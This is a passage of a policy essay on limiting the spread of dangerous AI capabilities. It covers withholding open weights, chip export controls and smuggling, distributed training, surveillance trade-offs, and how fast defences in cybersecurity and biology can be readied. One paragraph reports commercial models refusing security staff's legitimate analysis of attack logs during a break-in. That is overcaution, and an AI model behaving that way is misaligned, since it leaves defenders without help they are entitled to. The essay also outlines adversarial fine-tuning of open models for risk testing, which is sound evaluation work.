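Before publishing a model, a developer can also measure how dangerous others could make it. OpenAI did this in 2025 with its open-weight gpt-oss models by training them as an attacker might and testing the results. This cannot make a dangerous model safe, but the developer learns about the risk before release.

### Whom withholding delays

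If a developer withholds a model, some people wait for it and others get an equivalent elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* bases its mathematical model on this difference. In it, a developer has a finished AI model that can both help and harm. The developer can keep control of access, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish them immediately with safeguards, or publish them with almost none.

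Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries such as spy agencies and organised criminals find a substitute at a yearly rate λ_S. Defenders outside the selected group, such as small companies and volunteers who maintain free software, find one at a rate λ_D. The chance that a group is still waiting after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). If having the model is worth *q* to that group, publishing it adds an expected

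*q*e^(−λ*t*)

to what the group can do at time *t*. The faster a group finds substitutes, the less it gains from publication. The paper's illustrative rates give these results for one year, and the last row uses its limiting case of attackers with no other source.

| Group | Yearly rate of finding a substitute | Average wait | Share still without one after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 39% |
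| Defenders outside the selected group | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | about 0 | indefinite | about 100% |

The main result is that withholding gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access over defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. With these rates, withholding delays defenders longer than it delays those adversaries. The main argument for withholding is that it delays opportunistic attackers even longer. A group that wants a pathogen and has no laboratory contacts is probably an opportunistic attacker.

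Restrictions can hamper defenders, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The company's security staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacking agent. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack code. They completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, running on their own machines. Nobody has measured how often restrictions hamper defenders in this way.

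Giving defenders a head start helps only if they finish their protective work before the adversary finds a substitute and before the weights come out. If defenders finish at a yearly rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

[μ / (μ + λ_S)] × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

With the paper's illustrative value of 2.5 for μ, a two-month head start, about as long as Mythos Preview had, succeeds 32% of the time. A one-year head start succeeds 70% of the time, and a longer one never succeeds more than 72% of the time. Beyond a certain point, speeding up repairs helps more than prolonging the restriction.

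The paper then compares all four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, scoring each on its benefits, its harms and the disadvantage of being unable to recall published weights. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, a head start in 31%, controlled access in 18% and publishing with few safeguards in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend on the range of assumptions tested. Widening the range raised the share for controlled access to 32%, and narrowing it cut the share to 8%. The result also depended on how much harm opportunistic attackers would do. Controlled access came out best in 38% of cases when that harm was in the top quarter of its range, and in under 3% when it was in the bottom quarter.

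None of these rates is based on data, and the mathematics assumes that each group finds its substitute independently. Publishing a strong open-weight model breaks that assumption, since everyone can download it on the same day. I think the general lesson still holds: a developer's restraint delays attackers while no equivalent model is available to them, but once one is, further restraint mostly delays defenders who are unable or not allowed to use the equivalent.

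### The open-weights dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3's launch turned these questions into a political fight. The US government considered measures against Chinese open-weight models, including sanctions on laboratories it accused of distilling American ones. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the government not to restrict open weights. Google and OpenAI signed later, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported. Anthropic did not sign, and critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business. The signatories also had commercial interests; Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that open models run on.

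Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never asked for a ban, and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would address neither of his main worries, because an authoritarian government could give its army a powerful model without publishing it, and people planning attacks are seldom legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily favours defenders.

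One argument for open models is that some people would otherwise go without. Open models let hospitals keep patients' data on their own machines and let researchers study how the models work internally. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and argues that most of the rest can obtain advanced AI of their own only by adapting weights that others publish. He expects that if governments cut off that supply, people will turn to unsupervised channels. He points to a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that their staff were using forbidden AI tools. The survey is good evidence that bans lead ordinary users to hide their use. It is much less relevant to restricting only the few models that could help cause mass deaths, because ordinary users don't need those abilities.

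*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that if America stopped publishing models, the world would use Chinese ones, some with weaker safeguards. Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. He also wants the leading closed laboratories to sell rival American companies the right to distil their models. These measures would deliberately spread the general abilities of frontier models faster, and would be safer only if developers learned to remove the dangerous abilities permanently.

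Testing models before release has the widest support of any proposal. Özcan and colleagues had suggested something similar a year earlier, with openness depending on demonstrated safety. They noted that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Compulsory tests would prevent this in the countries that adopted them. The tests would have to cover open models with their safeguards removed, and somebody would need the power to block publication. Amodei concedes that the tests would also have to be global, including China, and thinks the Chinese government might agree because an engineered pandemic would threaten China too.

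Such tests, like any control tied to a fixed level of capability, will become harder to enforce each year as costs fall. The industry proposals that Amodei welcomes would exempt start-ups and universities because their models are less capable, but that exemption would cover dangerous models once smaller developers can build them.

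## Keeping chips in few hands

Weights and methods are information, so a single leak can put them beyond control. Chips are physical objects that can't be copied like files, and very few companies can make good ones. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. To print the finest patterns on them, it needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the chips. Barnett thinks a simpler way of making AI chips is unlikely to appear soon, because new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature.

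Most of the world's AI computing power is also in relatively few large data centres, which need so much electricity and cooling that they are hard to hide. A government can therefore track new chips from factory to buyer fairly easily. Finding chips that companies have already sold is much harder, and Barnett warns that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

### How governments control chips

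An export control makes it illegal to sell certain goods to certain buyers without a licence. The American controls also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Sellers have to find out who the buyer is, who owns it and where the chips will end up. Smugglers get round these checks by buying through a front company in a country that faces fewer restrictions, then shipping the chips on.

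Location tracking would let a government check where a chip is after the sale. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes a time *t*, the chip's distance *d* from the server can be no more than

*d* = *ct*/2,

where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in a Chinese data centre, since even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away. The method fails if somebody extracts the key and puts it in a decoy near the server. Barnett therefore wants the mechanism to resist tampering, and wants chips to stop working unless they can prove where they are. This would do nothing about the millions of chips already in use.

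A government can also discourage sales to small buyers and have them rent computing power over the internet instead. The chips then stay in a few large data centers, whose owners can check customers' identities and cut them off. But renting lets customers use chips they could not legally import, and Chinese companies did this on a large scale.

### American controls on China in late 2026

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with slightly weaker versions for the Chinese market. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restricted those too. BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls in December 2024. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced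 Chips to China* (2025) explains that the new rule covered memory above a set data rate per unit of area, which included all high-bandwidth memory then in production.

The government later relaxed some of these controls. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials began to judge each licence application for certain chips separately instead of presuming they would refuse it. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to American customers. Buyers must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

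In November 2026 BIS restricted remote access to chips. Under the new rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

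The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary judged that these countries pose a higher than normal risk of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). At the same time, BIS formally abolished the export category for model weights that the previous administration created in January 2025. The government can still restrict a particular model, as it did with Fable 5 in June, but its standing controls now apply mainly to hardware.

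Congress may go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, though the older H200 would remain available case by case. Another, the Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would have required exported chips to verify their location. The House had not yet voted on the defence bill when *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported the release of its text on 8 December.

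### Smuggling and scarcity

Large numbers of chips have reached China anyway. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis has a much higher cumulative figure, with restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts having reached China, according to the summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this would be around a million H100s or a smaller number of newer chips.

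Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, is one suspected route for Nvidia's chips into China. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that American officials began investigating it in 2024 as part of a wider inquiry into companies suspected of diverting the chips. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, with some of the chips possibly going on to China.

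Legal sales could soon matter as much as smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed applications to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, of which BIS had approved more than 879,000. The records list these as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they do not show how many arrived. Sellers applied to export almost four times as many chips as officials approved, which suggests that the controls hold back sales, although some applications may overlap or cover more chips than the customer needs.

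Chinese developers have complained about the shortage themselves. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on chips from Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia.

DeepSeek is also the best example of scarcity encouraging efficiency. It trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China with slower connections between chips. Its engineers wrote low-level code to keep the chips working while data moved between them, and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time. The final run took about two months and used 2.8 million chip-hours, which would have cost $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding research and failed attempts.

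This is weaker evidence against the controls than it may appear. DeepSeek bought its H800s while they were still legal, so V3 shows what a company could do under the loose early rules. American companies also have an incentive to cut costs, and DeepSeek published its methods, so rivals with far more chips could use them too. The controls probably pushed Chinese engineers to save computing power sooner than they otherwise would have, but those engineers would very likely have preferred to have more chips.

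It is also unclear how much further along Chinese developers would be without the controls, because their lag of four to eight months behind the best public models results from chip shortages, smuggled and rented chips, distillation and good engineering together. In the long run, the controls could weaken themselves by giving Chinese chipmakers a large protected market. If China built a complete supply chain, America would lose much of its power to decide who gets chips.

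### Building a model and running one

Chip controls can do much more to limit who trains the next frontier model than who runs a released one, because running a model takes so few chips. Suppose there are ten million AI chips in the world and governments track 99% of them. The other 100,000 might be enough to train a frontier model, but somebody would have to gather, connect and power them, which would be hard to hide.

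A small group of missing chips is enough to run a model. In compressed form, Kimi K3 fits comfortably on 16 H200s, or two ordinary servers, so the same 100,000 chips could run about 6,250 copies, each in a different place. To prevent even one unauthorised copy, governments would have to account for all but one or two chips in every million and stop legal owners from misusing theirs.

The new American limit on remote access shows the same gap. About 760 H100s are far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, but they could run dozens of copies of K3. They could also repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months, and the same number of chips will be able to train better models as algorithms improve.

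Chip controls can still affect terrorist groups indirectly, by slowing the Chinese companies that publish most of the strongest open models. Anthropic argues that the controls help against misuse because they make it harder to train models outside the reach of American law. If they delay Chinese open-weight models by a few months, everyone has that much longer to prepare. But other developers, including American ones, also publish weights, and the delay ends as soon as anyone releases a sufficiently capable open model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that the controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right points.

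### Distributed training

A limit on cluster size relies on developers needing all their chips in one place. Distributed training spreads the work over several smaller sites. In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, calculates how the weights should change to fit its share of the data, and averages its result with those of the other groups. This averaging happens after every step, which may take only seconds, so the connections between groups have to be extremely fast.

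Sites that jointly train a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, must each send about 200 gigabytes in every exchange. If they exchange after every ten-second step, each site has to send 160 gigabits per second, far more than an ordinary internet connection can carry. If they instead work separately for 500 steps and then average the results, each site needs only 320 megabits per second, which many offices have.

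A method called DiLoCo works this way. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2023 that eight separate groups of chips could train a small language model about as well as a single connected system while communicating 500 times less. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. That run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet were still about a thousand times smaller than those at the frontier. Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods.

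Distributed training doesn't reduce the total number of chips a developer needs. If anything, it needs slightly more, because training tends to be less efficient when sites average their results less often. Limiting the total supply of chips therefore still works, but limits on the size of each cluster can fail. For example, a company could rent 700 H100s in each of 100 data centres and stay below the American limit in every one. BIS partly anticipated this by counting linked data centres as one, even if the link is only digital. But somebody still has to notice the link, which is hard when it carries only 320 megabits per second of encrypted traffic.

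Memory is a further obstacle. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips have to store the weights, the intended changes to them and some running averages. Eight H200s together have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, enough to train a model with around 70 billion parameters. A model with a trillion parameters would need 16 terabytes, or more than 110 H200s at every site, unless the sites split the model between them and communicated much more. Barnett therefore suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. Barnett's other suggestions are to have internet providers look for suspicious data transfers, or to leave the search to intelligence agencies.

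Distributed training is therefore mainly useful to a government or company that already has thousands of chips in scattered places, such as smuggled chips. It would do little for a terrorist group, because downloading a model would be far easier than running a hundred secret sites.

### If bombs needed less uranium every year

Toner's comparison with nuclear weapons shows what happens when a control on materials has to last. The task of real nuclear inspectors stays fairly stable. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly the amount that could make a bomb. Uranium-235 is less than 1% of natural uranium, and separating it takes large, specialised plants. Better centrifuges have made those plants easier to hide, but nobody has found a way to make a bomb with a few grams.

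The table below assumes that the uranium needed for a bomb in Toner's imaginary world falls tenfold a year, which is close to Ho's best guess for how fast the compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls. It also assumes that soil contains three parts per million of uranium, all of which can be extracted. The last column applies the same rate of decline to a model that initially needs 100,000 chips.

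| Year | Uranium-235 for a bomb | Soil containing that much | Chips to train the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 kg | 1.2 million tonnes | 100,000 |
| 1 | 2.5 kg | 120,000 tonnes | 10,000 |
| 2 | 250 g | 12,000 tonnes | 1,000 |
| 3 | 25 g | 1,200 tonnes | 100 |
| 4 | 2.5 g | 120 tonnes | 10 |

By year four of the thought experiment, making a bomb takes as much uranium as there is in the top metre of soil in a garden about nine metres square. Inspectors are then less likely to catch a bomb-maker than when they had a few dozen plants to visit. In the AI equivalent, inspectors go from watching a few giant data centres to looking for ten chips in a cupboard.

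Toner's uranium comparison is too pessimistic about tracking. Chips are made in factories rather than mined, so governments could keep tracking new ones at the factory even after small numbers became dangerous. The comparison is also too optimistic, because a trained model can be copied and uranium can't. Every bomb-maker in Toner's scenario needs some uranium, but a group with only a few chips can download a model that somebody else has trained, without waiting until those chips are enough to train its own.

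The rate of decline also depends partly on policy. A government in the imaginary world might do better to restrict research on smaller bombs than to inspect gardens. Barnett's proposed limits on AI research follow the same logic. But enforcing them would mean monitoring what scientists write and discuss, which would also reduce freedom.

### Watching every computer

Governments could still try to control small clusters by registering every powerful chip, requiring proof of its location, and restricting it to approved models. These controls would have to cover the tens of millions of gaming cards people own. Officials would also need to inspect what private computers were doing and search for stored copies of forbidden weights. Even one uncooperative country could give people a place to avoid the controls. Barnett thinks controlling chips would probably become infeasible if a single consumer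 GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers when surveillance on this scale might be justified. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to put a ball back. Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. This turned out to be physically impossible, but scientists did not know that in advance.

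Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably solve global problems that require cooperation or stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation if they could. Bostrom thinks the hypothesis is plausible enough to take seriously, but does not claim that it is true.

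A few such people could be enough. If 10 million people had a weapon of this kind and one in 10 million tried to use it each year, there would be an average of one attempt a year. Even if police stopped 99% of attempts, there would be about a 10% chance that one succeeded within a decade. Ordinary policing would not be nearly good enough, because it mostly catches people after a crime.

Bostrom therefore describes a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI systems screen the recordings and alert human officers, who can intervene before an attack. He presents this as an extreme case, and also discusses slowing dangerous technologies and developing protective ones first. But he argues that extremely effective preventive policing might be the only thing that would work against a weapon anyone could make.

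The obvious objection is that such a system would destroy everyone's freedom. People behave differently when officials can see and hear them, and a government with these powers could crush any opposition. The danger could also be permanent, because the panopticon would need something close to world government if any place outside its reach would defeat it. In his 2008 chapter *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that past totalitarian states changed partly because freer countries existed alongside them, and that a totalitarian world government could last far longer. Bostrom acknowledges the risk of despotism, so the disagreement is mainly about whether that risk is greater than the risk from the weapon.

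For AI, the comparison depends on how many people would have to be watched. Inspecting several hundred large data centres would affect companies that already accept audits and safety rules, and would intrude very little on anyone's private life. Inspecting every small cluster would affect universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses. Control would start to require something like Bostrom's panopticon only if it extended to home computers. Toner urges people who only want to delay the spread of capabilities by a year or two not to imply that they want totalitarian surveillance.

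Timing further weakens the case for such surveillance. If a dangerous model's weights became public, the model could be running on gaming cards within about a year, and no government could build a worldwide monitoring system that quickly. A government would have to build it beforehand, while the danger was still only predicted. It could promise to leave the system off until an emergency, but its citizens would have to trust every later government to keep that promise.

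## Whether defences can be ready in time

The argument's fifth and last premise is that defences will not be ready when a dangerous capability becomes widely available. Software companies, hospitals and health ministries can make this premise false by preparing their defences, without controlling who has which model. Whether they finish in time depends on how long the work takes and how much warning they get.

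### The adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer opens on the date *t*₀ when somebody can clearly forecast a dangerous ability, and closes on the date *t*₂ when almost anyone can get a model that has it. If the first developer has such a model at *t*₁, the length of the buffer is

*B* = *t*₂ − *t*₀ = (*t*₁ − *t*₀) + (*t*₂ − *t*₁).

The time defenders have to prepare is the advance warning they get before a model is trained, plus the lag between training and the ability's spread. The lag has recently been four to eight months for general abilities. The warning is negative if a developer notices the ability only after training the model. With a six-month lag, a forecast made a year before training gives defenders 18 months, while a discovery two months after training gives them four.

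Toner wants to lengthen the buffer at both ends. Developers can make *t*₂ later by keeping their newest models private for a while. They and others can make *t*₀ earlier through better forecasting, such as uplift trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Forecasting may have more room for improvement. Anthropic's strict limits on Mythos Preview lasted two months, so a warning a year earlier would have helped defenders far more than the limits did.

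A defence is ready in time if

*D* < *B*,

where *D* is the time needed to choose it, pay for it, build it and put it to use. If the same people have to deal with several threats one after another, the sum of those times has to fit inside the buffer.

This is why Toner doubts that the approach would work if AI advanced very fast. Several new kinds of misuse could arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption, international crises and AI systems that people could not control. In that case, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." A single threat could also defeat the approach. For example, someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would close the buffer without warning. She still thinks defenders would do better to use whatever time they get than to rely on restricting access.

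### Reducing harm after a capability has spread

*Adaptation* is a broader idea than the buffer. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define it as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, taking its existence and spread as given. They divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops the capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, this causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Nonproliferation works on the first two stages and adaptation on the other three.

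Avoidance makes a dangerous use harder or less attractive, defence lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, and remedy limits the damage if it does. Against terrorists who use AI to attack a power grid, Bernardi and colleagues suggest international agreements to catch and prosecute them, AI tools that find and patch flaws first, and backup power for hospitals. Toner's suggestions for biology fit the same three categories. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes an attack harder to attempt, protective equipment prevents some infections, and vaccines limit the damage later.

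Most of these measures also work against attackers who use no AI, and some help with natural disasters. They also let people use AI freely for harmless purposes, whereas a model that lacks virology knowledge is of little use to biology students as well as terrorists.

Adapting means repeatedly identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking the results. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it does this well. They also point out that knowing what to do is often not enough, as when societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after scientists understood them. *D* can therefore be long even when the defence is simple.

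Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that policy should focus on resilience. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. They argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce and creates single points of failure, because if everyone depends on a few approved models, a flaw in one affects everyone. They also think safeguards inside a model are weak because the model lacks context. A request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or a fraudster, and the text may be identical. An email provider or web browser that detects a suspicious link is better placed to stop the fraud.

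This argument is convincing for fraud, where defenders see thousands of attempts and can learn from the failures. It is less convincing for rare attacks that could kill millions. Slow adoption also hurts defenders. A hospital that takes years to adopt AI will probably take years to adopt AI-based security too, while criminal groups can adopt new tools without going through a formal purchasing process.

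### Months to prepare, days to patch

AISI found a lag in hacking ability of four to seven months in its July tests, and describes this as time for defenders who can use the best closed models to prepare. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to get ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

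This appears to be enough time to install security updates, since the reported median patching times are all shorter than four months. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 a year earlier. The credit-rating company Moody's found longer medians of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using and 107 days for others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*).

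However, defenders also have limited time to patch each flaw once its existence becomes public. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its figure from the security company Rapid7, for the third quarter of 2026. The figure covers only exploited flaws, but those are the ones that matter. If organisations patch at a constant rate, with a median time to patch of *m* days, the share still exposed after *t* days is 2^(−*t*/*m*), which gives these values.

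| Median time to patch | Exposed after one week | After four months | After seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 89% | 14% | 3% |
| 87 days | 95% | 38% | 18% |

So defenders could fix most of the flaws they know about before criminals get a better model, and still be exposed in the week after each announcement. The figures for later months are probably too optimistic, because some organisations never patch. Verizon found that the organisations it studied had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as under attack, down from 38% the year before. The data predate the recent surge in AI-assisted bug hunting, so AI does not explain the decline.

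AI has since made the week after a security fix is announced more dangerous. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), written for Epoch AI, found that an open-weight model could turn published fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. Browser makers have responded by shipping updates every week.

Attackers may now need only a hint to find a software flaw. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains open-source software, posted a proposed fix for a flaw in a web library. He reports that probes for that exact flaw hit his server within minutes, and that his own AI agents could find the flaw from a rough description (Madhavapeddy, 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*). Maintainers usually prepare a fix privately and then announce it. This relies on outsiders not working out the flaw in the meantime.

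Two critical flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, tested that practice in October. Several parties had found them using GPT-5.6 Sol, and the plan was to distribute the fix before describing the problem. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dan Lorenc, whose team heard that something was coming in PHP and independently found the same flaw that night. Lorenc then decided to ship corrected versions early, and the secrecy ended more than six hours before the planned release, which is enough time for many websites to be attacked.

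Fixing software flaws now takes longer than finding them. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, and that reviewers confirmed 1,587 serious flaws. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 of them, and by 22 May maintainers had patched 75. That number is low partly because some of the reports were only weeks old. But several maintainers had also asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they did not have enough people to write the fixes. In March, seven organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had put up $12.5 million to help maintainers handle the large number of reports, according to the Atlantic Council.

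Major organisations are also publishing serious flaws faster. Epoch AI (2026) found that they published about 1,550 in June 2026, more than three times the highest monthly figure before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Installing a fix permanently removes the flaw from that computer. Until then, the published flaw gives attackers a clue about how to break in, and overworked staff such as hospital technicians have one more update to install.

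Security companies have begun to pool AI-discovered flaws privately and send the fixes to paying customers or approved members before the public. Saini, in *Security and Vendor response*, worries that the safety of free software will come to depend on subscriptions. Giving selected defenders a head start reduces the number of easy targets, but the organisations that get the fixes last will often be those least able to protect themselves.

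Cybersecurity defences can therefore be ready in time for much of the economy, especially phones, browsers and online services that update automatically. They will be late for water plants, small hospitals and old equipment unless somebody pays to replace the equipment or disconnect it from the internet. For those places *D* is measured in years, and a few more months of lag would not make the defences ready in time.

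### Why biology takes longer

Toner thinks the buffer for AI that can help novices make known pathogens has been open since early 2025. She cites the safety report on OpenAI's Deep Research tool, in which the company described its models as "on the cusp" of giving such help.

In 2025, developers released some models with extra biological safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If open-weight models lag as far behind in biology as they do in general ability, equally capable models were available to download by about the middle of 2026. The studies of lag did not cover biology, so this date is uncertain. But the time the lag gave to prepare defences may already have run out, in which case the main obstacle for novices is now the difficulty of getting materials and doing the laboratory work.

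Vaccines cannot be ready within a lag of months. The Covid-19 vaccines were the fastest ever developed, but regulators authorised the first fully tested one just under 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. It took until late 2021 for half the world's population to receive even one dose. In his July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei called defence against an engineered pandemic a multi-year job at best, citing the American vaccine programme, while a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly.

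To be much faster next time, the G7 countries backed a target in 2021 of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even that would be too slow without other measures. If infections doubled every three days, a single case would become more than eight billion in 100 days. If protective equipment and other precautions stretched the doubling time to nine days, there would be about 2,200 cases after 100 days. Real outbreaks do not grow so regularly, but slowing the spread matters at least as much as speeding up the vaccine.

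Toner's list of biological defences therefore includes several that don't depend on which pathogen an attacker chooses. Governments can stockpile masks and protective suits, monitor for unusual disease, and build factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. They can also fund research into broad-spectrum antivirals, though it may take many years and might not succeed. A stockpile needs no scientific breakthrough, so a government that ordered one at the first clear warning might have it within a couple of years.

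DNA screening also depends mostly on political will. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen and who the customer is. The Biden administration included screening rules in its 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked the order 15 months later, in January 2025. Such short-lived rules are of limited use against a danger that will last much longer. Screening also works well only if nearly every supplier takes part.

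### Attacks that outpace every defence

Some attacks might succeed however well defenders prepare, and Hendrycks and colleagues fear this is true of attacks with new pathogens. Defenders have to protect billions of people against many possible pathogens, but an attacker needs only one release to succeed. If the pathogen spreads easily before anyone falls ill, much of the damage is already unavoidable when the response begins.

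Better AI would not remove this disadvantage, because designing a vaccine in a day saves little time if testing, manufacture and delivery still take a year.

Bernardi and colleagues accept that some harms may be permanent and may happen faster than institutions can respond. Societies made roads safer partly by learning from accidents, but that method fails if the first accident is a pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience is weakest for harms like these, because it relies on people noticing problems while they are still small.

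Biological defence is still useful. Stockpiled masks would reduce deaths in an attack they could not prevent, and screening would stop careless attackers. Protection against natural pandemics justifies much of the cost anyway. But a defence that saved half the victims of a catastrophe would still leave a catastrophic death toll. Slowing access to the capability is more valuable for the worst pathogens than for hacking, since defenders could use the extra years.

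### The cryptography discoveries of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch cannot remove them, and users have to switch to different algorithms.

The companies had already told the US government. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted internal access to the findings and began strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help develop such attacks. They urged everyone to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematical problems chosen to resist future quantum computers and does not share these weaknesses.

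Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The relevant adversaries are therefore mostly governments, which are also the hardest to keep from matching frontier AI capabilities.

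The case fits Toner's scheme unusually well. The frontier companies found the danger first, kept the details private and gave defenders a clear instruction. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years over their own switch, but now intend to finish it in the first half of 2027, within seven months of the announcement. A lag of four to eight months might give them just enough time. The NCSC's deadline for the highest-priority British systems, however, is still the end of 2030, four years away. If a hostile government finds the weaknesses in 2027, some of those systems will remain exposed for three years.

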